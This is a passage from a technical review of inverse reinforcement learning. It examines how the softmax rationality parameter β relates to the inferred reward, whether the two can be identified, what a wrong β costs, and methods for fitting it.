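### Comparisons, pushes and the off switch

People reveal what they want in other ways than by demonstrating a task. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the softmax to these by treating each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. The learner needs to know what the options were and which robot path, or mixture of paths, each one stands for. Then

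P(choice) ∝ exp(β × expected reward of the paths the choice stands for)

| Feedback | The options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two paths shown | That path |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | That path |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new point |
| Off switch | Press it, or do nothing | The path cut short with the robot standing still, or the planned path |
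| State of a room | Every state the room could be in | The past behaviour that would have led to it |

Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug to finish a task worth 2. The learner thinks it equally likely that crossing the rug is harmless or that it reduces the reward by 5. Stopping is worth 0. At β = 1, the person presses the off switch with probability 0.95 if crossing is harmful and 0.12 if it is harmless. A press therefore raises the odds that crossing is harmful to 8 to 1. If the person does nothing, the odds are about 19 to 1 that crossing is harmless.

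That second inference depends on the person having been there to press the switch. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes an implicit set of options, so the learner can assume the wrong set and infer a worse reward.

They too justify the exponential with a maximum-entropy argument. They imagine a person who settles for choices that are on average within some margin of the best. The most evenly spread distribution with that average is a softmax, and a wider margin means a lower β.

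Their treatment of demonstrations has to change when outcomes are uncertain. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out that nobody can choose a whole path in advance if part of it depends on chance, so they use soft action values for demonstrations and keep the path formula for comparisons.

### What the formula assumes about mistakes

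The action-based versions make the strong assumption that mistakes are independent from step to step. If a tired driver misses two exits in a row and each miss has a probability of 0.05, the model treats the pair as a coincidence with a probability of 0.0025. It cannot account for tiredness unless someone adds it to the state.

Under the softmax, mistakes also get rarer as they lose more value, however easy they are to spot. A chess player can lose the same amount by leaving a queen undefended or by missing a trap ten moves deep. The softmax makes these two errors equally likely in the same position, although the first is much easier to see. In the soft version, the value lost through a mistake includes the later options it closes off.

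Finally, the formula assumes that the person has correct beliefs and full foresight, since the action values come from the true transition probabilities and include consequences up to the end of the task. Unlike the food-truck model, it cannot represent someone who walks to a closed café because they think it is open.

A good fit to behaviour is weak evidence that the learned reward is what the person values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that the softmax model can reproduce any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. The learner only has to set each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability under that policy, and the result fits perfectly even though it may not be what the person values.

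### Ten copies of the same route

The softmax has another flaw, unrelated to human error. It obeys Luce's choice axiom, so the ratio between two options' probabilities doesn't depend on what else is available. Under this axiom, adding a near-copy of one option takes probability from all the others, which it should not do. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) traces this standard counterexample to a 1960 review by Debreu.

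Suppose a person reaching for a cup behind a vase can take one path to the left or one to the right, and the two are equally good. The softmax gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding nine equally good left-hand paths to the list of options, each about a centimetre from the next, gives all eleven paths a probability of 1/11. The probability of going left rises to 0.91, although nothing about the person has changed. A learner that uses this list and sees someone go each way half the time would infer, at β = 1, that the right-hand path is worth 2.3 more than each left-hand path. Paths through space vary continuously, so the number of near-copies can depend on how an engineer generated the list.

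*LESS is More* (Bobu and colleagues, 2020) builds on a fix called the attribute rule, in which the person first chooses an attribute, such as "left", and then chooses among the options that have it. The probabilities of left and right return to 0.5 each, and each of the ten left-hand paths gets 0.05. The paper extends this rule to paths with continuous features, which may have no exact labels in common. It divides each path's weight by its total similarity to all the available paths, so ten near-copies together get about as much weight as one path.

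In the food court, three stalls with different menus may deserve some bonus for variety, but three doors to the same stall do not. A softmax over soft values or trajectories gives both the same bonus. A similarity measure can tell them apart only if it includes the differences that matter to the person. If it leaves out whether a cup of coffee passes over a laptop, it will treat two paths as the same even though the person sees them as very different.

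*Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* addresses the same problem for models that choose from a list. Its method estimates which options are redundant from how similar the model's internal representations of them are, so an analyst doesn't have to group them by hand. The proof that copies have no effect applies only to copies with identical representations, and paths a centimetre apart would not normally have identical representations.

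## Can the rationality parameter and the reward be told apart if the softmax is correct?

The rationality parameter β and the reward can't be told apart from behaviour alone. Even if a person chooses exactly as the softmax predicts and a learner observes unlimited choices, those choices reveal only the product of β and the reward. Someone with weak preferences and a high β can therefore behave exactly like someone with strong preferences and a low β.

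### Why the scale drops out

Multiply every reward by a positive number c. The total reward along every path becomes c times as large, and the best plan is still the best, so every optimal action value also becomes c times as large. If β shrinks by the same factor, the softmax stays the same:

exp((β/c) × c Q(s, a)) = exp(β Q(s, a))

The pairs (β, R) and (β/c, cR) produce the same policy in every state, so they give any recording the same probability, however long it is.

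Suppose a person picks the café over the shop 88% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.88/0.12 is about 2, so β times the difference in value is about 2. A β of 1 with a difference of 2 fits these choices as well as a β of 4 with a difference of 0.5.

For optimal action values, a formula in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) comes down to

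Q(s, best action) − Q(s, a) = (1/β) × log [ P(best action | s) / P(a | s) ]

A learner can estimate the logarithm by counting choices, but no count gives the factor 1/β in front of it.

The learner can still infer the relative sizes of the gaps in reward. If the same person picks the shop over a bakery 73% of the time, the gap between café and shop is about twice the gap between shop and bakery, whatever β is. The person's mistakes make this inference possible, because a perfect chooser would reveal only the order of the three.

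A learner can put a prior on β as well as on the reward and use Bayes' rule to estimate both, but the estimates then depend on the priors. Ghosal and colleagues mention a method of this kind, which fits β to behaviour while averaging over the unknown reward. Suppose the learner knows the figure of 88% exactly, thinks any gap between 0 and 3 equally likely, and has a prior on β that favours no particular scale. Its median estimate of β is 1.33. If the prior on the gap runs from 0 to 6 instead, the median is 0.67. More data will not bring the two estimates together, because the learner already knows the 88% exactly.

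### A formula that seems to separate them

With soft action values, halving β still offsets doubling the rewards if the formula divides the entropy bonus by β, because the bonus then doubles too. But Ghosal and colleagues define the soft value of a state as the average of Q(s, a) − log P(a | s), which gives the bonus a weight of 1 whatever β is. The two definitions agree only at β = 1.

In the earlier example of the café and the food court with three stalls, both definitions give the café a probability of 0.29 at β = 1. Doubling the rewards and halving β leaves this probability at 0.29 if the bonus grows with 1/β, but raises it to 0.41 if the bonus is fixed.

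With the fixed bonus, a learner could work out β from how much less popular the food court becomes when one stall closes. But this assumes that a choice of three equal stalls is worth exactly log 3, or about 1.1, units of reward more than a single stall. A person who cares less about variety would look noisier than they are. The learner can separate β from the reward because of a convention about the unit of reward, which it cannot confirm from the person's choices.

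### Two more ambiguities

Potential shaping changes a reward without changing behaviour. It assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and Φ is 3 in a park and 0 everywhere else. The walker gains 2.7 on entering the park and loses 3 on leaving it. If they leave one step after entering, discounting shrinks the loss to 2.7, which cancels the gain. The added rewards also cancel over longer stays, so the park becomes neither more nor less attractive.

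The other ambiguity arises when the reward depends on what happens next. If a bus comes half the time, a reward of 2 if it comes and 0 if it doesn't has the same average as a reward of 1 either way. Only the average affects the action values, so an observer cannot infer from behaviour how the reward divides between the two outcomes.

Skalse and Abate prove that if β is known, these are the only ambiguities left, whether the softmax uses optimal or soft action values. Neither changes which of two policies is better in the environment where the learner watched the person, but they can matter in other environments. For example, if the bus starts coming every time, waiting for it is worth 2 under the first reward and 1 under the second.

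Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for every reward that fits a given policy, using soft action values and rewards that depend only on the state and action:

R(s, a) = (1/β) log P(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[ v(s′) ]

Here v can be any function of the state. With 100 states and four actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy provides only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves 100 free numbers, one value of v for each state. Cao and colleagues treat β as known. If it is unknown, there is one more free number.

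A common way to remove the freedom in v is to fix the reward of one action in every state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) gives the example of an outside option, such as buying nothing, to which an analyst might reasonably assign a reward of zero. Fixing a reward at zero doesn't determine the scale, because multiplying all rewards by c leaves that reward unchanged.

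Another way is to prefer simple rewards. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that can change over time and look for the one that changes least often or needs the fewest features. That doesn't determine the reward's scale either, since doubling a reward changes neither count.

### Watching people in more than one environment

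A second environment can remove the shaping ambiguity. Suppose another person in the park example has the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5. Under the shaped reward, they would gain 2.7 and lose only 1.5 by passing through the park, so they should detour through it. If they don't, the learner can rule out the shaped reward.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to an added constant if their transition probabilities or discount factors differ in the right way. If the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions for identifying the reward from two or three demonstrators who share it.

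One environment is sometimes enough. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks with a fixed number of steps and deterministic outcomes. The path formula of maximum-entropy IRL holds for these tasks, so comparing the probabilities of two paths gives the difference in their total reward. Whether these differences determine the reward of each step depends on the environment's layout.

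Suppose a mouse has to move on every turn in a corridor of alternating black and white squares. Any run of ten moves lands on five squares of each colour. Adding 1 to the reward of every black square therefore adds 5 to the total reward of every run, so the mouse's behaviour does not change. If the mouse may also stand still, the number of black squares varies from run to run, and the extra reward affects its choices.

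Kim and colleagues prove a general version of this for layouts in which the mouse can get from anywhere to anywhere. If the task is long enough, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. Standing still is a loop of length 1, which guarantees this condition, so they advise neuroscientists to build mazes that let the mouse stay put.

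None of these results recovers β, because they all take the weight on entropy as given. Adding environments would not identify β either, since multiplying the reward by a positive constant and dividing β by the same constant leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment. Cao and colleagues mention that Amin and Singh had earlier left out the entropy term and could determine the reward only up to a shift and a scale, even with well-chosen environments.

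### What fixes the scale

The value of β depends on the unit of the reward. If the reward is in dollars, β = 2 means that each extra dollar of value adds 2 to the log-odds of choosing an option. If the reward is in cents, the same person has β = 0.02. To estimate β, the learner needs some part of the reward in known units.

The simplest way to tell β and the reward apart is to fix the scale of the reward with a known cost, such as the cost of 1 per straight step in the maze studies. If someone then takes the shorter of two routes 88% of the time when the difference is two steps, β is 1 per step. If the assumed cost is wrong, the estimate of β will be wrong too. For example, someone who enjoys walking would mind the extra steps less than assumed, so the estimated β would be too low.

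A finite list of goals lets us tell β and the reward apart if each goal comes with a definite reward. If the café and the shop can only differ in value by 1, in either direction, a person who chooses the café 88% of the time must have β = 2. If the café could also be worth 2 more than the shop, β = 1 would fit as well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) describes a method in which each subgoal is a single place with reward C. Only the product of β and C affects the predicted choices, so picking a value for C sets the unit for β.

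A learner can also normalise the reward, for instance by requiring the squares of its weights to sum to 1. This always produces a value of β, but that value also depends on how strongly the person feels. Someone who hardly cares where they eat gets a low β, just like someone who has a strong preference but chooses carelessly. An upper limit on the reward is a weaker constraint and gives only a lower bound on β. If the gap between café and shop is at most 3, the figure of 88% implies only that β is at least 0.67.

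The most direct method is calibration, in which the person acts on a reward that the learner already knows. Ghosal and colleagues give people a stated reward and choose the β that makes their responses most probable. If someone picks the better of two options 88% of the time when its reward is 1 higher, their β is 2. If they later choose the café over the shop 73% of the time, the café is worth about 0.5 more to them, assuming they are as careful in this choice as they were in the calibration task.

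### Several people and the economists' scale parameter

Watching several people who share a reward determines only the ratios of their β values. Suppose Ann chooses the café over the shop 88% of the time and Ben does so 73% of the time. If the difference in reward between the café and the shop is the same for both, Ann's β is twice Ben's, but the values could be 2 and 1 or 4 and 2. Even the ratio depends on assuming that they share a reward. If the difference is half as large for Ben as for Ann, the same choices fit equal values of β.

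Economists have the same problem with logit models, which they use to study choices such as which brand to buy. As van der Laan and colleagues explain, the softmax with γ = 0 is the standard multinomial logit. Its scale parameter does the same job as β, and gets smaller as the random part of each option's value, seen only by the actor, gets larger. Van der Laan and colleagues set the temperature to 1 because the data cannot separate it from the size of the reward, which they note is usual in both fields.

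Swait and Louviere (1993) showed why this matters when analysts compare two data sets. Suppose one survey of coffee buyers gives a coefficient of 4 for good flavour and −2 for each extra dollar of price, while another gives 2 and −1. Both groups would pay $2 for good flavour, so their tastes may be identical, and the second group's coefficients may be smaller only because its choices are noisier. Swait and Louviere's method estimates the ratio of the two scales, then tests whether the coefficients agree after adjusting for it, but it can't determine the scale of either survey on its own.

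### A wrong β can leave the ranking intact

For many purposes the scale of the reward doesn't matter. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, redistribution across next states and multiplication by a positive number. If the true β is 4 and the learner assumes 1, it infers a reward four times too large. Apart from the effects of shaping and redistribution, every policy's expected total reward is also four times too large, so the order stays the same.

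In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate turn this into a theorem about wrong models. A learner that assumes softmax choice with the wrong β still infers a reward that ranks every policy correctly. The true β may depend on the reward, as it would if people took more care over things that matter more to them, but it must stay the same throughout the task. For the softmax over optimal action values, a wrong β is the only error in the model of behaviour that always leaves the full ranking correct.

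The theorem assumes that the learner knows the person's full policy and may choose any reward function. It also applies only to the ranking in the environment where the learner watched the person. With little data or a short list of candidate rewards, the rescaled reward may not be available. Experiments have found that a wrong β can then do real harm.

Fixing part of the reward can remove the protection too. Suppose a person chooses a better café over a nearby one 73% of the time, although the extra walk reduces their reward by 1. If their true β is 1, the better café is worth 2 more to them before subtracting the walking penalty. A learner that is given the correct penalty but wrongly assumes β = 0.25 infers that the better café is worth 5 more. If that café then moves and the penalty rises to 3, the person will usually choose the nearby café, but the learner predicts that they will usually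 choose the better one. A learner that also had to infer the penalty would have overestimated both the better café's extra value and the penalty by a factor of four, and so ranked the cafés correctly. The first learner could have avoided the mistake by using the known penalty to estimate β, for instance from choices between a long and a short route to the same café.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find the same rescaling when the learner chooses the environments in which an expert gives demonstrations. If the expert's β differs from the assumed one, the expert acts as if the reward were multiplied by the true β divided by the assumed β. This holds as long as the rescaled reward stays within the learner's limit on reward size.

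They also find that a mismatch between the true and assumed β causes a loss that more demonstrations do not remove. For small mismatches, this loss is at most proportional to (true β / assumed β − 1)², so the bound is four times as high for a 20% mismatch as for a 10% one.

This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, because Villin and colleagues use a different measure. They score the softmax policy that follows from the learned reward by adding an entropy bonus to the true reward it earns. Suppose one option is worth 1 more than another, the assumed β is 1 and the expert's is 2. The learned gap is 2, so the resulting policy picks the better option 88% of the time instead of 73%. It earns more reward, but its score falls by about 0.07 because the entropy bonus shrinks by more than the reward grows. An agent that always took the best option under the learned reward would lose no true reward.

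### When the ranking is not enough

The scale matters when weighing one person's reward against another's. Suppose Ann chooses a warm room 88% of the time and Ben, who shares it, chooses a cool one 73% of the time. If both have β = 1, Ann gains 2 from a warm room and Ben loses 1, so the warm room gives the higher total. If Ann's β is 4 instead, she gains only 0.5 and the cool room gives the higher total, even though neither person's own ranking has changed. Calibrating both rewards with money would put them in dollars, but a dollar may still matter more to one person than to the other.

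Risk is a less obvious case, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change which gamble has the higher expected value. But it can change the choice of a planner that also penalises variance. Suppose a planner scores a gamble by its mean minus a fifth of its variance. An even chance of gaining 3 or losing 1 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 4, so it scores 0.2 and the planner accepts it. If the learned reward is four times too large, the mean becomes 4 and the variance becomes 64, so the score drops to −8.8 and the planner refuses.

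A machine also needs the scale of the reward to decide when to ask for help. Suppose it has a 10% chance of picking the wrong option, and interrupting the person reduces the reward by 0.1. If the wrong option is worse by 2, acting without asking has an expected loss of 0.2, so the machine should ask. If the wrong option is worse by only 0.5, the expected loss is 0.05, so it should act without asking.

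How far the machine should trust the answer also depends on β. In the earlier example of the robot about to cross a rug, a press of the off switch at β = 1 raised the odds that crossing was harmful from even to 8 to 1. With the same rewards and β = 0.25, the press raises the odds only to 1.8 to 1.

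## What does a wrong value of the parameter cost, and can it be fitted?

A learner with the wrong β can lose a lot of reward if it has little data and cannot rescale the reward to make up for the error. Setting β too high usually does more harm than setting it too low. A learner can fit β fairly easily if it first observes people acting on a reward it already knows. Fitting β together with an unknown reward requires further assumptions, and there is little evidence that this recovers the right reward.

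### Fitting β on known rewards

Ghosal and colleagues asked whether it is safe to use a default β, since most earlier work had set it to 1 or some other fixed value for every kind of feedback. They simulated people in 10-by-10 grids, with a goal in one corner and each remaining tile in one of four colours. The unknown reward gives each colour a number. The learner considers 1,000 candidate rewards, all scaled so that the squares of the four numbers sum to 1.

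The simulated people gave demonstrations, compared pairs of paths, or stopped the robot. To stop the robot, a person picked the step t at which its planned path should end, with probability proportional to exp(β × reward earned up to t).

For each kind of feedback, the learner first fitted β on four known rewards, with five responses to each. It then used this β to infer an unknown reward from five more responses. Ghosal and colleagues compared it with a learner that assumed β = 1 and one that had the true β. They scored all three by normalised regret:

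regret = 1 − (reward earned − reward of random behaviour) / (best possible reward − reward of random behaviour)

A regret of 0 means the learner did as well as if it had known the true reward, and a regret of 1 means it did no better than random behaviour.

When the simulated people were softmax choosers, the twenty calibration responses were enough to estimate β well. The average error in β was between 0.048 and 0.06 for the three kinds of feedback, and the learner with the fitted β did about as well as the one with the true β. The default of β = 1 did much worse when people were a lot noisier than it implies, but only slightly worse when they were more careful. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise guessing a low β if no good estimate is available.

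Underestimating β is still a problem if the numbers in the reward matter. The default's estimates of the four colour values were less accurate when it underestimated β, even though its regret stayed low. Ghosal and colleagues explain this by noting that adding a constant to a reward can leave behaviour unchanged. Another likely reason is that an uncertain learner averages over many different candidates, which shrinks its estimate towards zero without necessarily changing the order of the colours.

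### Why too high is worse than too low

Suppose the café is worth 2 more than the shop to a person with β = 0.5, who therefore picks the café 73% of the time. The learner has two candidate rewards, one where the café is worth 2 more and one where both places are worth the same. Over five days, the person goes to the café four times and to the shop once.

| Assumed β | What the learner concludes |
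|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 to 1 that the café is better |
| 0.5 (true value) | 2.5 to 1 that the café is better |
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 that the café is better |
| 5 | 690 to 1 that the two are equal |

The learner is less sure of the right answer if it assumes a β five times too low, but almost certain of the wrong answer if it assumes a β ten times too high. At β = 5, someone who valued the café 2 units more than the shop would go to the shop about once in 22,000 visits, so the learner gives the single trip to the shop more weight than the four trips to the café.

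Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong β only rescales the reward, but their theorem doesn't help here because the rescaled reward is not among the candidates. At β = 5, the reward that fits this person makes the café worth 0.2 more, since 5 × 0.2 equals 0.5 × 2. If we add that reward to the list, the learner favours it by 2.5 to 1 over the reward that values the options equally, and again ranks the café first.

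In the grid experiments, every candidate reward had the same size, so the learner could not shrink the reward to offset a β that was too high. With only five responses, a few mistakes can make a false reward seem to fit well, and a β that is too high makes the learner too confident in it. For demonstrations, Ghosal and colleagues' formula includes a fixed entropy bonus, so even rescaling the reward freely would not have cancelled the error exactly.

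They prove a bound that partly explains the asymmetry. Under the true reward, the learner's model gives a choice that is worse than the best option by L a probability of at most exp(−βL). For a mistake that loses 2, this limit is 0.14 at β = 1 and 0.00005 at β = 5. A learner that overestimates β can therefore treat one ordinary mistake as overwhelming evidence against the true reward.

One way to limit the damage from a wrong β is to assume that people sometimes choose at random, however much the options differ in reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a version by Christiano and others in which people follow the softmax 90% of the time and otherwise choose at random. In the café example, this raises the probability of the trip to the shop from 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 20. The learner then favours the right answer by 1.3 to 1, even at β = 5.

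Bajgar and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with Q-based variational IRL. They tested gridworld demonstrators with four values of β, ranging from random to optimal behaviour, and had the learner assume each of the four values for each demonstrator. They repeated this over 30 random seeds with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a β below the true one. More generally, underestimating β slightly was better than overestimating it.

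Bajgar and colleagues' gridworld learner had a bell-shaped prior on each state's reward, which makes very large rewards improbable without ruling them out. So the asymmetry doesn't depend on a strictly fixed scale. However, they measured how much probability the learner gave to the best action compared with the demonstrator, rather than how much reward it lost. Their result therefore supports guessing slightly low when the goal is to predict behaviour, but is weaker evidence about regret.

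### Does β matter if the person never makes a mistake?

Ghosal and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why a low β should be safe. Their first proposition is that if a person always chooses the best option, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any finite β the learner assumes, meaning that no other reward would make the person's choices more probable.

This is false as stated. The proof starts from the fact that the chosen option has the highest true reward. The next step is that the true reward function maximises exp(β × reward of the chosen option), and the last is that it therefore maximises the probability of the choice. The last step omits the sum over all the options, by which the exponential must be divided to give a probability. The starting fact also compares options under one reward function, whereas maximum likelihood compares reward functions for one choice.

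Two options are enough for a counterexample. Suppose the café is truly worth 0.1 more than the shop, and the person picks the café. At β = 1, the true reward gives that choice a probability of 0.52. A false reward that makes the café worth 2 more gives it 0.88, so the false reward has the higher likelihood. If the person never errs, further choices between the same two places favour the false reward even more.

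When a person chooses perfectly, assuming a low β still never makes the true reward look very improbable, because that reward always makes their choice at least as probable as it would be under random picking. The assumed β need not make the ranking wrong either, as in the counterexample, where both rewards put the café first.

The original conclusion can also be right if the questions are varied enough. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, all candidate weight vectors have the same length, and the learner sees very many comparisons that vary evenly in every direction. By symmetry, the true reward then has the highest likelihood whatever positive β the learner assumes. Five responses are far too few for this argument to apply, so the advice to guess low rests mainly on the simulations.

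### People with systematic biases

The people simulated so far made softmax errors. Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people who plan with a bias and then choose by softmax, with β = 1, from the distorted values, so no single β describes these people correctly.

They tried three biases in demonstrations. A myopic person discounts future rewards too heavily. A person with an extremal bias gives too much weight to the most intense moment, and in the extreme case cares only about the highest reward on a path. An optimist overestimates the chance of good outcomes, and a pessimist underestimates it. The simulation models both by multiplying the true probability of each outcome by exp(τ × its value), with τ positive for optimism and negative for pessimism.

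Fitting β reduced regret for the myopic and extremal people, but not for the optimists and pessimists. The learner with a fitted β often had much higher regret than one that knew the exact bias. When people had both the myopic and extremal biases at moderate strength, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the correct model. The standard errors are about 0.1, so the last two figures are hard to tell apart.

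The benefit of fitting β also depended on the kind of feedback. In further tests with myopia, fitting β helped substantially over part of the range when the feedback was comparisons, but hardly helped when the feedback was stopping the robot. Some biases should affect only certain kinds of feedback. For example, someone who misjudges where a move will lead can plan badly and still compare two finished paths correctly.

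To find out why fitting sometimes fails, Ghosal and colleagues calculated the best β for a biased person under many different rewards. When the person was myopic, the best β was about the same for every reward, so a β fitted on known rewards also worked for an unknown one. It varied more when the person was optimistic, and strong optimism also produced behaviour that no candidate reward could explain well.

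With a discount factor of 0.1, the myopic person's behaviour looked close to softmax choice, and the best β hardly changed from reward to reward. But the learner still did worse than one that knew the bias, because all the candidate rewards fit such short-sighted behaviour about equally well.

The fitted β may help partly because it is lower than the default. When Ghosal and colleagues lowered the default from 1 to 0.5 for myopic demonstrations, the results came closer to those with the fitted β. Raising it to 5 made the results worse. So some of the gain comes from treating a biased person's choices as weaker evidence, which requires no understanding of the bias.

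### When a comparison is better than a demonstration

Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are more informative than comparisons only when β is high, even though a person giving a demonstration chooses from every possible path instead of just two. At low β, the learner gets more information from a well-chosen comparison, even if people are equally noisy in both.

In a simple example, a person can go to any of 20 places. One of two places is worth 2 to them and the other is worth −2, but the learner doesn't know which is which. The other 18 places are worth 0. At β = 0.1, the person goes to one of the two informative places only 10% of the time, and a trip anywhere else gives the learner no information. If the learner instead asks the person to choose between those two places, every answer changes the odds of which one is worth 2 by a factor of 1.5.

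At β = 3, the person goes straight to the place they like 96% of the time, so a demonstration is almost as good as asking. It is better if the learner also doesn't know which pair of places to ask about, because a careful person will reveal the right one without being asked.

A learner that chooses its own questions therefore uses β twice, once to pick a question and once to interpret the answer. In one test, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stopping the robot, while the default was 1 for all three. The right β was especially important for picking questions in this test, because the learner using the default underrated comparisons. In another test, the default of 10 was too high for every kind of feedback, and the right β mattered more for interpreting the answers.

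### Seven people and five known rewards

The same study included seven real people, aged 21 to 58. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, which they could see on the screen. The demonstrations were deliberately hard. The grid updated six times a second, and the marker kept sliding in its last direction if the person didn't press a key in time. The comparisons had no time limit.

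Ghosal and colleagues inferred each of the five rewards as if it were unknown, using a β fitted to the person's responses to the other four. The fitted β worked better than the default of 1 on demonstrations (p = 0.02), and more clearly so when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). It made no clear difference on comparisons alone (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly.

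This is decent evidence that β carries over from one reward to another when the task and interface stay the same, but the sample is small, with 35 trials from seven people. The participants were also following a reward they had been given, so the study doesn't show whether they would be equally careful when acting on their own wishes. Ghosal and colleagues say that it may be difficult to give people a calibration reward outside the laboratory.

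### Estimating β and the reward together

Without a calibration reward, differences between people might still be useful. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, simulated 21 teachers who compared restaurants, with β values from 0 to 4. Their learner did better by picking the most informative teacher for each question than by always querying the most careful one. It started with careful teachers to find out which restaurant was better, then moved to noisier ones, whose mistakes show how large the difference is. But the learner was given every teacher's β, and Barnett and colleagues left estimating β along with the reward to future work.

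Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) estimate the reward and each person's β together in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. Their method, IRLEED, assumes everyone has the same reward but sees it with a personal error. If θ is the list of weights in the shared reward, person i acts on the weights θ + εᵢ and chooses by softmax with their own βᵢ. The error εᵢ describes the person's accuracy, and βᵢ describes their precision.

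The method alternates between predicting each person's behaviour and adjusting the three sets of numbers. If, under the reward a person seems to be using, their recorded behaviour earns less than the model predicts, the method lowers their βᵢ. It moves the shared reward towards one that would explain everyone's behaviour, giving more weight to people with a high β.

Fitting is difficult because a person's behaviour depends only on the product βᵢ(θ + εᵢ). Ann and Ben pick the café over the shop 88% and 73% of the time, so their products are 2 and 1. The café could be worth 1 more than the shop to both of them, with β values of 2 and 1 and no personal errors. But the shop could also be worth 1 more, with both β values equal to 1, if Ann overrates the café by 3 and Ben by 2.

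Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true shared reward maximises the likelihood, but they can't guarantee recovering it because, as they note, other rewards do too. In fact, every shared reward fits the data equally well with some set of personal errors, so the likelihood alone can't distinguish the true one.

For their larger tasks, they therefore assume that people differ only slightly from the shared reward, and penalise large personal errors. This would favour the first explanation of Ann and Ben over the second. The penalty can't correct a bias that everyone has, because it is smallest when the shared reward includes the common part of the error.

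Beliaev and Pedarsani simulated five demonstrators at a time in gridworlds, under 121 combinations of accuracy and precision. IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better on average than those of maximum-entropy IRL. The gain was larger when demonstrators had inaccurate rewards, especially if they acted on them precisely. These demonstrators followed IRLEED's own model. Their errors were random with an average of zero, so they tended to cancel out across demonstrators, and a shared bias would be a harder test.

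The other experiments compared IRLEED with IQ-Learn, a method that treats all demonstrations as equally good. This table shows scores relative to the best demonstrator for the first two tasks (balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft) and ordinary game scores for the two Atari games.

| Task | Demonstrations | IQ-Learn | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Simulated, imprecise and inaccurate | 0.96 | 1.56 |
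| Lunar Lander | Simulated, imprecise and inaccurate | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Space Invaders | Simulated expert only | 754 | 768 |
| Space Invaders | Simulated expert and human players | 755 | 910 |
| Qbert | Simulated expert only | 8,092 | 8,049 |
| Qbert | Simulated expert and human players | 8,182 | 9,336 |

The Atari results give little evidence on whether IRLEED can separate people's mistakes from their preferences, because the human players had scored higher than the simulated expert in both games. Their recordings were hard to use because the colours and frame rate differed from the simulation, so the results show that it helps to keep track of where each recording came from. In a simulated hopping task, IRLEED coped better than IQ-Learn with a mixture of good and bad demonstrations, but it did worse with the mixture than with good demonstrations alone. Beliaev and Pedarsani checked the recovered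 reward only in the gridworlds.

Another approach is to ask for data that separates the two explanations. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature of the task its own β. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee might concentrate on keeping it upright and pay no attention to how close it comes to a laptop. The demonstrations alone don't show whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it. Their method looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, tells the person which feature is uncertain, and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind.

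Merker and colleagues tested the requests on 12 people with a real robot arm. Normalised reward rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it asked for more demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when it first showed people what it had learned. The gain is small, and the robot always named the right feature, so the study didn't test how well the method detects that feature. The method also switches β between a high and a low value, both tuned on simulated feedback, rather than estimating it from the person. It chooses the value based on what it infers the person was attending to.

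A third option is to estimate the reward first and the noise afterwards. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) fits a reward to comparisons, then holds it fixed while estimating a noise scale and the share of answers that people gave the wrong way round. This gives the scale a definite value, but only relative to the reward from the first step. The stated uncertainty in the share of reversed answers also excludes uncertainty in that reward.

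Other recent work lets β vary more finely. According to the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), several methods give each annotator a separate β, and newer ones let it depend on the context or on facts about the annotator. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts β for individual responses, to rely less on answers that a cognitive bias may have affected. Using more β values can capture differences in reliability that a single value would miss, but each extra value can also be adjusted to fit a choice without changing the reward.

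Bajgar and colleagues gave their learner the true β in their main experiments and left estimating it from the demonstrations for future work.

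## How does a wrong noise model distort the inferred reward?

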